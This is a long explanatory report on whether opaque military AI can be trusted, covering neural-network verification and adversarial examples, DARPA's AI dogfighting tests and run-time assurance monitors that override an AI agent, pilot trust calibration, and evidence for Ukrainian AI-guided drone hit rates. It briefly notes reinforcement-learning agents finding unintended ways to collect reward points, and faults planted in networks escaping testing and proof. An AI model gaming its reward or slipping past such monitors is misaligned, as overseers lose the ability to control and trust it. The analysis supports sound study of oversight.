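The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The largest classifier had 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer design for image recognition, were much smaller, yet 77 questions about them remained unanswered. Their designers had already cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the networks labeled only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

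The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13, including one from the winner. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none, although Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had written it in two months under the direction of two researchers. If a tool reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the offending input, but there is no such simple check when a tool reports that a property holds. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. The people who set those questions had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. The organizers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

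### Adversarial examples

Most of the image questions in the competition concern adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. An attacker can find the alteration with the same derivatives that produce a saliency map, because those derivatives show which way to change each pixel to lower the score for the correct label.

Tiny changes to a picture can fool a network because the picture has so many values. In a simple linear score, for example, each of a picture's 150,528 values (the input size of the large classifier) might have a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every value by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 0.015, nearly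 400 times smaller. Real networks aren't linear, but they often behave almost linearly over such small changes. Testers who add random noise to pictures can therefore find no fault in a network that an attacker could fool easily.

Proof is a natural answer because it covers every direction, including the worst. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose values are each within δ of those of x. The proof gets harder as δ grows. For one ACAS Xu encounter, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advisory was stable for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

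Engineers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but the networks become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network for small color pictures that labeled 83.5 percent of test pictures correctly. For 66 percent, a verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to two brightness steps. Another network, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, labeled 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 percent.

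These proofs cover only changes within the stated range. A net draped over an enemy tank, or a cloud, changes thousands of pixels by far more than eight steps. One set of 100 competition questions used a physical change, the movement of an indoor robot's camera, and the winning tool proved 93 of them. But the camera moved only about a hundredth of a millimeter or turned a tiny fraction of a degree.

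A robustness proof also starts from one particular picture, and it guarantees only that the label stays the same when that picture changes slightly. If the network mislabels a bus as a tank, the proof guarantees that it will also mislabel slightly altered versions of the picture. A drone in flight keeps taking new pictures, none of which was the starting point of a proof.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

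A commander might want proof that a network will never label a hospital as a target, but an engineer would first have to define, in pixel values, which images show a hospital. This is hard because the same building produces almost entirely different pixel values at noon and at dusk, or from the north and from above. An image of the hospital may be closer to one of a barracks in the same light than to one of the same hospital an hour later. A surrendering soldier is also hard to define this way, since he may have raised hands, a white cloth or a rifle on the ground. An exact definition would itself be a perfect detector, so the network would hardly be needed.

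Some researchers get around this by adding a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers. In one competition problem, a generator produces road scenes from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tool has to prove that another network estimates the distance correctly from every picture the generator can produce within a given range. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 questions. This method lets researchers state the requirement in terms of distance instead of pixels, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If an army built a generator of hospital pictures, the proof would not cover a field hospital in a school gym unless the generator could produce pictures of one.

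People can also get a requirement wrong when the inputs are plain numbers. One of Katz and colleagues' properties was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The property failed on 35 networks, and the researchers then decided that this behavior was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties against the tables and found that four fail on at least one. Some of these failures are in situations for which Katz and colleagues had never claimed the property. Engineers must still decide whether the table or the property is the standard of correctness.

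A proof also doesn't help when the specification is faulty, as it was for the Patriot software that misclassified the British Tornado. The software's criteria were too broad, so a valid proof that it applied them correctly would not have protected the aircraft's crew.

### What happens outside the network

The network gives a new advisory every second as the drone turns and the geometry changes, so it might satisfy all ten properties and still steer the drone into the intruder through a series of individually reasonable turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for such sequences by working backward from every near-collision, defined as the aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the positions from which the networks would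 have ordered the turn that led there, and repeated the step. If this took them back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, they had found a complete path from safety to near-collision.

Bak and Tran rounded positions to a grid to limit their number, then refined the grid until they found paths that also led the original networks into near-collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly to commands, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which make collisions easier to avoid than they would be in real conditions.

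The proof does not cover sensor errors either. The "strong right" property applies when the network's input puts the intruder between 250 and 400 feet away. If the radar reports 4,000 feet when the true distance is 400, the network can satisfy the property and still fail to turn. A proof can also miss mistakes in the data behind a network, because showing that the network matches a table does not show that the table is correct.

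The arithmetic in a proof can differ from the arithmetic in the running network, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers and computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first, and processors that do many sums at once may vary the order. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct adversarial images that exploit rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers should therefore examine the network as it runs on its actual hardware and software, which takes far more computation. Faults deliberately planted in a network may escape both testing and proof.

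### The case for proof, and where it applies

Advocates of proof can accept most of these limits and still argue that a partial guarantee is worth having. Unlike a count of trials without failures, a proof covers every input in its range, so it still holds if an enemy chooses the worst one. Engineers could also rerun all 186 ACAS Xu questions after every retraining, since at 116 seconds each they take at most six hours.

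A failed proof is useful too, since it gives engineers a specific input to examine and retrain on. Researchers can often extend a proof that is too narrow. Under stricter assumptions about the drone's speed, Bak and Tran proved the whole sequence of turns safe for the version of the system that rounds positions to a grid. Where the network is too complicated to prove correct, engineers can add a simple, checked program that can override it.

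Boniol and colleagues avoided using a network by converting each table into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 and left every advisory unchanged. The diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when it faces several intruders at once, so they can't yet replace the tables completely. But they weaken the case for an opaque network in this job, since the tables' size was the main reason for using one.

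The military functions best suited to proof have a few physical quantities as inputs, and requirements that an engineer can state in the same units. Collision avoidance and keeping a small drone stable both fit this description, and predicting wear in aircraft parts is another good candidate. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the competition's networks for predicting wear, wants such proofs to help it win approval from aviation authorities. One of its requirements is that the estimate of a part's remaining life should move in the right direction as the sensor readings change.

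Target recognition in camera pictures cannot be proved correct in this way, except for the limited question of whether a label stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Some rules about using weapons can be stated in numbers, such as a minimum distance between the aim point and friendly troops. An engineer could prove that a network obeys such a rule, but a few lines of ordinary code could enforce it more simply. Both methods would depend on someone having entered the troops' correct position.

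## AI-flown fighter aircraft: building pilots' trust in stages

Each ACAS Xu network only chooses among five advisories, but a network that flies a fighter in a dogfight (close-range air combat) has to work the controls continuously against an opponent. Nobody can write down a property that defines fighting well, so DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program tried to build trust mainly through experience. It planned to fly AI agents first in simulators, then on small drones, and finally on full-size aircraft such as the F-16.

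### Five wins in a simulator

The first step was a contest, described in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a simulator and a set of practice opponents, the simplest of which flew straight and level. Eight teams, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin, then built agents to fight one against one in the simulator.

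The laboratory's strongest practice opponent learned by reinforcement learning, fighting saved copies of its earlier versions. Each time it won often enough, the software saved a new copy for it to beat. An agent scored only at the end of a fight has little to learn from at first. Engineers can award extra points along the way for behavior they consider good, but agents often find unintended ways to collect them, so the laboratory started its agent on easier tasks instead. Because nobody told the agent which maneuvers to use, there was no record to consult about why it chose one.

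On August 20, 2020, an AI agent from the defense contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", five fights to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL. It won by flying straight at its opponents and shooting, a difficult tactic that fighter pilots seldom use. Banger had to fight in virtual reality, which fighter pilots don't typically train in, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other agents.

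Lifeboat Foundation's *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* (2022) quotes a commentator named Mock, who told viewers, "From the fighter-pilot world, we trust what works." Mock added that the AI had worked in one limited scenario. The evidence was thin even there. By the formula for trials without a failure, an agent that wins five fights out of five could still lose up to 45 percent of such fights, at 95 percent confidence. Heron also flew its agent on drones 74 times without a crash, which supports a claim that the crash rate is below about 4 percent per flight, at the same confidence.

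### Into a real F-16

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded their AI agents into it at Edwards Air Force Base in California and made several flights over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

By September 2023 the team had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That month the agents fought a crewed F-16. They progressed from defensive to offensive maneuvers, then to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in 1.1 seconds. Pilots on board the AI-flown aircraft could take control with a safety switch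 but never needed to during the dogfights. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who had won.

The absence of takeovers shows that nothing in those fights looked dangerous enough to stop. It is weak evidence of how good the agents' tactics were, and the score would have been more useful for judging that. The team also changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, so the 21 flights are not a track record for a single version of the software.

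Engineers could update the AI agents quickly because the aircraft has a safety trip system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said a team can fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly it again within hours without running into safety problems.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, lists three shortcomings of the X-62A tests: they had no real-world sensors, no contested environments and no uncooperative adversaries. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School have since added an infrared sensor. In April 2026, an AI agent used it to find a T-38 jet and fly into position to intercept the jet, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026)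 reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

The threats have remained artificial. In 2025 the same partners trained agents to dodge missiles in simplified, randomly varied simulations, then tested them in the air. Aerospace America quotes a passenger named Wang calling one such flight "extremely nauseating". Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the missile was a simulated warning and that the AI responded to it without the pilot's input.

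In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet instead of the single special aircraft used earlier. The F-16 was one of a group fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, who had commanded the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and by then managed DARPA's follow-up program, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war and how far people can trust it.

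### Keeping an aircraft above a minimum altitude

Engineers can stop an agent from flying into the ground without understanding it. In run-time assurance, a simple, checked program monitors the complex one and takes over when a safety limit is about to be crossed. Some military jets already do this for human pilots. If their software predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

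Suppose an agent must stay above 18,700 feet and is descending at 300 feet per second. Its backup maneuver is a pull-up that slows the descent by 32 feet per second each second.

1. The monitor repeatedly calculates how low the aircraft would go if the pull-up began now. Stopping a descent of v feet per second at a rate of a uses up v²/2a feet, which here is about 1,400. From 21,000 feet the aircraft would level off at 19,600, with 900 feet to spare, so the agent keeps control.
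2. The threshold is the altitude at which nothing is left to spare, in this case 20,100 feet. It depends on the descent. At 600 feet per second the pull-up would need about 5,600 feet, and the threshold would be 24,300.
3. At the threshold the program takes over, ignores the agent and pulls up. The aircraft levels off at 18,700 feet about nine seconds later. A real system would start somewhat earlier, to leave a margin.
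4. The program hands control back when the agent's commands would no longer take the aircraft through the floor. If the agent dives again, the program takes over again.

An abrupt takeover can ruin a maneuver that was nearly safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that takes over gradually. It sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands, (1 − λ) × the pilot's + λ × the backup's, where λ = e^(−βh). Here h is the room to spare and β determines how suddenly the backup takes over. With β set at 1/200 per foot, the example works out like this:

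| Altitude while descending at 300 feet per second | Lowest point if the pull-up starts now | Room to spare | Backup's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 feet | 19,600 feet | 900 feet | 1% |
| 20,500 feet | 19,100 feet | 400 feet | 14% |
| 20,200 feet | 18,800 feet | 100 feet | 61% |
| 20,100 feet | 18,700 feet | 0 feet | 100% |

In practice the growing share would slow the descent before the aircraft reached the last row.

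Singletary and colleagues tested the system on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. It passed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the backup maneuver was a level turn, and the limits were a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within these limits, and the pilot regained full control soon after steering away from the ceiling. While the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down because control kept shifting between the pilot and the system.

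No AI agent flew in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a similar safety program with a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A, and the program kept the network within its limits. The method doesn't depend on who or what sends the commands, which makes it attractive for opaque systems.

### What the limits leave out

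The mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues' model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. In some tests the aircraft exceeded its limit of 4 g by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model's. In the altitude example, an extra half-second of delay would let the aircraft descend another 150 feet and pass through the floor, unless engineers had allowed for the delay.

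The guarantee also covers only rules that someone can write down. In the dogfights, according to DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested agents to obey rules on collisions, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Engineers can express much of this in distances and angles, but they can't define good tactics that way. An agent that flew straight and level at 20,000 feet would obey the altitude limit and still be easy to shoot down.

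Identification is an even harder problem. A monitor could block every shot at an aircraft labeled friendly, but it would need a source for that label. The Patriot computer labeled a British Tornado as a missile, and a monitor that used the same label would have let the battery fire.

A limit can be dangerous in combat, because an agent with a floor of 18,700 feet can't dive to 10,000 feet to escape a missile. Testers can accept that because their missiles are simulated, but a commander at war might want to lower the floor, and would then rely more on the agent's judgment.

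### Does the pilot look away?

Under ACE, pilots were meant to manage a battle while the AI flew. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer, told Corridor Business Journal that a pilot who does this is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm" (*UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*). A pilot who constantly watches the AI can't manage the battle, even if he says on a questionnaire that he trusts it.

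The researchers therefore measured what pilots did. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), Colonel Dan Javorsek, who directed operational testing of the F-35 fighter, outlined an experiment that gives the pilot a mission commander's work during a partly automated dogfight. An eye tracker in the helmet records how the pilot divides attention between that work and the dogfight. A pilot who keeps working on the mission and leaves the aircraft to fight alone provides evidence of trust.

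In similar research at the University of Iowa, pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded their physical responses. *Automating Flight Control* describes how the AI produced the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. DARPA also considered counting how often pilots took over from the AI, much as self-driving car companies report miles per disengagement.

None of these measurements can show whether the trust is deserved. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation by an engineer at the company SoarTech, addresses this by comparing three probabilities: the agent's chance of success, the pilot's chance of success flying by hand, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. Suppose that in a given type of fight the pilot would win 70 percent of the time and the agent 50 percent. A pilot who believes the agent would win 80 percent is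 trusting it too much. If the agent would win 90 percent and the pilot believes it would win 60, the pilot is trusting it too little.

This definition is looser than calibrated trust. A pilot who believes the agent wins 75 percent of the time, when it wins 95 percent, badly underestimates it but still meets the definition, because leaving the agent in control is the better choice at either rate.

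SoarTech's researchers tried to keep pilots' estimates accurate with a helmet display that showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, and its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first indicator useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable. The agents also revised their assessments several times a second, faster than a person could follow.

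More recent results are encouraging. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) gave pilots combat-related tasks during live maneuvers while a simulated agent appeared to be in control. With a system that helped them divide their attention, the pilots did their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The main question remains open, though, because the system might also raise trust in a bad agent. Researchers could test this by secretly making the agent worse in some fights and checking whether pilots looked up from their tasks in time.

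PsyPost reports a simulation in which fighter pilots monitored four drones, and one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. Continuing to trust the others makes sense if the drones fail for separate reasons, but not if all four run the same network and share its errors.

Javorsek worried more about the lack of flight hours. Car companies had worked toward full autonomy for 20 years and driven hundreds of millions of miles with people ready to take over. The Air Force was attempting it with one aircraft and very few hours. Javorsek wanted to turn whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft and introduce the automation one feature at a time.

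### Maneuvers that nobody can explain

Javorsek saw a trade-off between explanation and novelty. A rule-based autopilot is easy to explain but never does anything new, while an agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning may invent tactics but is very hard to explain. Javorsek favored hybrids that make decisions using both written rules and learned networks.

Heron's head-on attacks show why this is difficult. They may have been a tactic that pilots had undervalued, or they may have worked only because an agent in a simulator loses nothing by risking a collision. A pilot could not tell which was true from an explanation such as "this pass gave the best chance of a hit". Flying the maneuver with a minimum distance between the aircraft would be more informative.

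Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until 2025, argued for relying on the agents because they react faster than people. In remarks reported by DefenseScoop, he said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, while an AI needs about a microsecond, and concluded: "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. After about an hour in the air, he told the Associated Press, in an interview excerpted by Slashdot, that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he expected people always to oversee their use.

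An hour in the cockpit gives a pilot some evidence about how an agent flies, but almost none about whether it would recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Speed is also a better argument for letting an agent maneuver than for letting it choose targets, because a pilot can often approve a target before the close fight begins.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, wants the Air Force to begin with narrow tasks. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, a panel at the Air and Space Forces Association's February 2026 conference, he argued that if a system becomes too complex too quickly, people lose their intuition for whether an output makes sense. On the same panel, Shannon Pallone of the Space Force said her team had to remove the automation from one system. The officers using it had to defend its recommendations to their bosses and had complained, "But I don't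 understand why it came up with that answer." Pallone thought the automation could return once they could defend the recommendations.

Unlike Pallone's officers, a pilot in a dogfight has no time to ask for reasons, but can study a recording afterward. The Air Force now does roughly this with its drones.

### Drone wingmen and the debate of 2026

The Air Force is building uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall has said that ACE's results contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. By late February 2026, RTX software had flown General Atomics' version and Shield AI software had flown Anduril's. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the program, told the AFA panel that an experimental unit would get the aircraft within months and that the jets would join large exercises in a couple of years. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI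 For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reported that by August the Air Force might soon choose contractors for the second batch.

Helfrich's team separates the software into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and follows a route, and engineers change it slowly. Mission autonomy chooses tactics within the limits that flight autonomy sets, so the team hopes to update it overnight or even between flights. The separation protects the aircraft from a bad update, much as run-time assurance does, but it doesn't protect the mission, because the new version may have worse tactics and no flight record. Helfrich said a person will make every decision to use lethal force.

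Pilots get to know the drones by flying with them thousands of times in simulation. Afterward they can see which commands the software gave and which inputs led to them. Helfrich admitted that this record doesn't explain everything, but it lets pilots decide whether they are comfortable with the behavior or want it changed.

At first the pilots wanted a lot of information on the tablet they use to direct the drones. With practice they asked for less, and experienced pilots told newcomers they wouldn't need it all. When an F-22 pilot directed a drone in live flight, the drone behaved as it had in simulation. Helfrich took the pilots' requests for less information as a sign of growing trust, and he may be right. But pilots who were becoming complacent would also ask for less, so the Air Force needs exercises in which the drone sometimes fails without warning.

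*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall, now out of office, also considers simulations and exercises the key to trust between operators and these drones. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) wrote in September that the Air Force's plans depend on whether airmen will trust AI, and that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents.

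Others want to move people further away from the decisions. At an Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defense company Epirus, discussed defenses against drone swarms, which leave only seconds to respond. He wants people in the loop at first, but eventually wants them only to start the process and then stay outside it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

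Part of the disagreement is about why airmen hesitate. In Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*, Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, said it takes strong leadership to overcome "cultural barriers". Hunter has a point if pilots are rejecting agents that outperform them. But ordering a squadron to use an agent doesn't make the agent more reliable, and a pilot who has seen it fly only a few dozen times has good reason to stay ready to switch it off.

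## Ukraine's machine-vision drones: what a combat record shows

AI-piloted fighter jets have flown few hours, but Ukrainian pilots have sent small AI-guided attack drones into combat many thousands of times against an enemy trying hard to stop them. If a record of performance can ever justify relying on an opaque system, these drones should be a good example.

Most of Ukraine's machine-vision drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters carrying explosives that a pilot in video goggles flies into a target. The pilot steers by radio, and Russian jammers disrupt the signal with noise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 meters around a valuable gun or vehicle. A drone therefore tends to lose its radio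 link to the pilot in the last seconds of an attack.

### What the pilot decides and what the network decides

The remedy is a small computer with a camera. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a version that costs $50 to $100. The pilot flies to the area, finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. A red square closes around the truck, and the software takes over without needing a radio link. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while a neural network keeps refining its outline, and another algorithm flies the drone toward the truck.

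The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. After jammers stopped two ordinary drones, a pilot with the call sign Lipa tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and a navigator checked the building against a map and locked on. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall.

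In an attack like this, the network only has to locate the target in each new image. Lipa and the navigator had already decided that the building was Russian-held and worth attacking. A tracking error can still kill the wrong people, but a pilot can see whether the square is on the right object before giving up control.

In some products, the software does more. Bumblebee draws green squares around possible targets, often before the pilot has noticed them. The New York Times also reports that software from X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, can find and strike an oil tank without a pilot. X-Drone's founder said its quadcopters can attack soldiers with or without a person's approval, and that a pilot can't abort the attack once the link fails. It is unclear whether any have found and attacked soldiers without that approval.

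Longer lock-on ranges also keep the pilot out of the decision for longer. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, extended its lock-on range from 400 meters to 2,000 by the summer of 2025. At 70 miles per hour, that is about 64 seconds of flight instead of 13. If a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted truck during that time and the link is down, nobody can call off the attack.

### Where the 80 percent came from

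The best-known hit rate for Ukraine's AI-guided drones, 80 percent, began as a forecast. In the summer of 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent and predicted about 80 percent with AI guidance, according to Nover, a writer for GZERO Media. By the following March, developers were claiming to have reached 80 percent. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article in that magazine, reports both their claim and the experience of "Michael", who commanded Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit. His unit had tested the guidance a couple of times and found the results "quite inconclusive". He thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 percent.

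CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed on these figures. Their agreement is some evidence, but people in the same small industry may all be repeating the same number, and CSIS doesn't give a count of flights.

The size of the improvement also depends on what guided drones are compared with. CSIS says the guidance makes success three to four times as likely, which is true if unguided drones succeed 20 percent of the time. But it says highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, and a guided drone is 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed as they are. A hit is a fairly loose standard, since operators expect the drone to strike somewhere on a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

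A sales pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent for Bumblebee, as the trade publication DroneXL (2026) notes. The pamphlet also mentions more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. The New York Times does not report how the manufacturer counted a hit.

More recent figures mostly show how widely Ukraine uses drones. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026. That figure covers drones of every kind and can't be turned into a hit rate without the number launched. The share with AI guidance was small until recently. Ukraine made close to three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, while NORDA and X-Drone had together supplied a little over 80,000 guidance modules and AI-equipped drones by the end of that year. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*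 (2026) reports that AI guidance has since spread to fixed-wing drones, which began relentlessly striking supply convoys far behind the front in spring 2026.

The evidence that the guidance survives jamming is stronger than the evidence for any particular hit rate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russians, in which a Ukrainian drone keeps its lock after losing the signal. Russian soldiers, who had no commercial interest in praising the drones, also reported that Bumblebees flew smoothly through jamming.

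### One team's flights, counted four ways

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and kept his own statistics. The team's drones had no AI guidance, but Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, shows how much a success rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
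| The drone hits the target, whether or not it explodes | Sorties flown | About 53% |
| The drone hits the target and explodes | Sorties flown | 43% |
| The drone hits the target and explodes | Missions that commanders requested | 20–30% |
| The drone does something that only an FPV drone could do | Missions | Under 10% |

The third rate is lower because the team turned down requests when weather, faults or jamming made a hit impossible. The last rate is very low because most of the targets had already been hit, usually by a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone. A manufacturer could honestly advertise the first rate, but a commander deciding what to buy would care more about the last two.

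Jajcay's numbers also allow a rough check of the 70 percent claims. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the sorties, and friendly jamming and interference from other drones brought down about 6 percent more. All the hits came from the remaining 63 percent. If the lost flights had hit their targets as often as the others, the team's success rate would have been 68 percent (43/63) instead of 43 percent. A rate of about 70 percent is therefore believable for guidance that defeats jamming completely, even if it aims no better than a person.

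Immunity to jamming probably could not have helped that team much more than this. The guidance helps only after the pilot has found the target, so a jammer that cuts the link before then still stops the attack. The drones lost to jamming were also probably attacking better-protected targets, which may be harder to hit for other reasons.

### Why pilots use them, and what they ask for

Pilots use the guidance because it lets them hit targets they otherwise couldn't. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank from 20 kilometers away and says the strike would have been impossible without AI. The drones are also easier to fly. Jajcay says the standard course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, while CSIS found that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less.

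Serhii, a Bumblebee pilot in the Khartia Brigade, had tested 15 semiautonomous drones and thought Bumblebee was the best. The captain who introduces new technology in the brigade also praised its software, but he and other technicians said that AI weapons in general tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The praise and the criticism are compatible, because a less accurate drone that reaches its target is more useful than an accurate one that crashes on the way.

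Pilots told Bumblebee's developers which features worked and which didn't, and the main complaint in The New York Times' account is that the drone has no night camera. None of the pilots quoted there asks for an explanation of what the network does. They have little use for one, since they chose the target themselves and can see the square around it. The drone also couldn't send them an explanation of an error in the last few seconds, because the enemy would have cut the link by then.

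CSIS warns that the black-box nature of AI makes outcomes unpredictable in combat, and that full autonomy will remain high-risk unless operators can understand the system's decisions. This second warning concerns weapons that don't yet exist in finished form. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, relies on human approval instead. He told Air Force Times, after an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians.

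### What drops out of the record

NORDA kept a company bulletin board of early hits, which included artillery pieces, trucks and a tank. The board shows that the product can hit a tank, but it would look much the same whether the drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time or 20 percent.

Videos have the same weakness. *Try and try again! Ukraine's AI drones defeat Russian electronic warfare* (Axe, 2025) describes footage of an AI-guided drone attacking a Russian howitzer with two earlier drones lying wrecked beside it. If the third drone succeeded, the success rate for this attack was 100 percent counted by target but only one in three counted by drone.

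Units that dislike a product also stop contributing to its record. Suppose ten units try a drone. Six of them hit on 75 percent of flights and fly it 200 times each. The other four hit on 30 percent and give up after 20 flights each. The combined record is 924 hits in 1,280 flights, or 72 percent, although the average of the ten units' hit rates is only 57 percent. Schmidt's team apparently made this problem worse by choosing some of Ukraine's best units for its trials. Serhii also said that teams flying Bumblebees get only important missions, mostly hunting artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how an average team would do against the full range of targets it meets.

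A fairer comparison would give the same pilots a batch of drones with the guidance switched on in a random half, and count every launch. None of the published rates comes from such a comparison. Khartia's officers, who collect a lot of data on their operations, could probably run one, but they would have good reason to keep the results secret.

Software updates are less of a problem for measuring hit rates than for showing that a failure is very rare. Suppose a drone has flown 1,000 missions, 200 on each of five software versions. If 70 percent of a version's flights hit, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the latest version beats a pilot who hits 40 percent of the time. Combining the versions would be a mistake, because an average of 70 percent could reflect a rise from 50 to 90 or a fall from 90 to 50.

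A fall is quite possible, because the Russians adapt. In April 2025, Bumblebees attacked an armored vehicle that carried a jammer and a lot of protective material. The vehicle kept driving after the first drone hit it, and a second one stopped it. Both sides also use inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS says AI can identify some of these decoys, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic recognition and says engineers have to keep retraining their networks on new data. Matviyuk said in 2026 that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged.

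A decoy that fools a drone can make the drone's combat record look better. If the drone hits an inflatable howitzer, the pilot may log a hit on a real one, and probably no one will check on the ground. The software's confidence score may not reveal the mistake either. Air Force Times describes an American targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence.

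### The same drone in another sector

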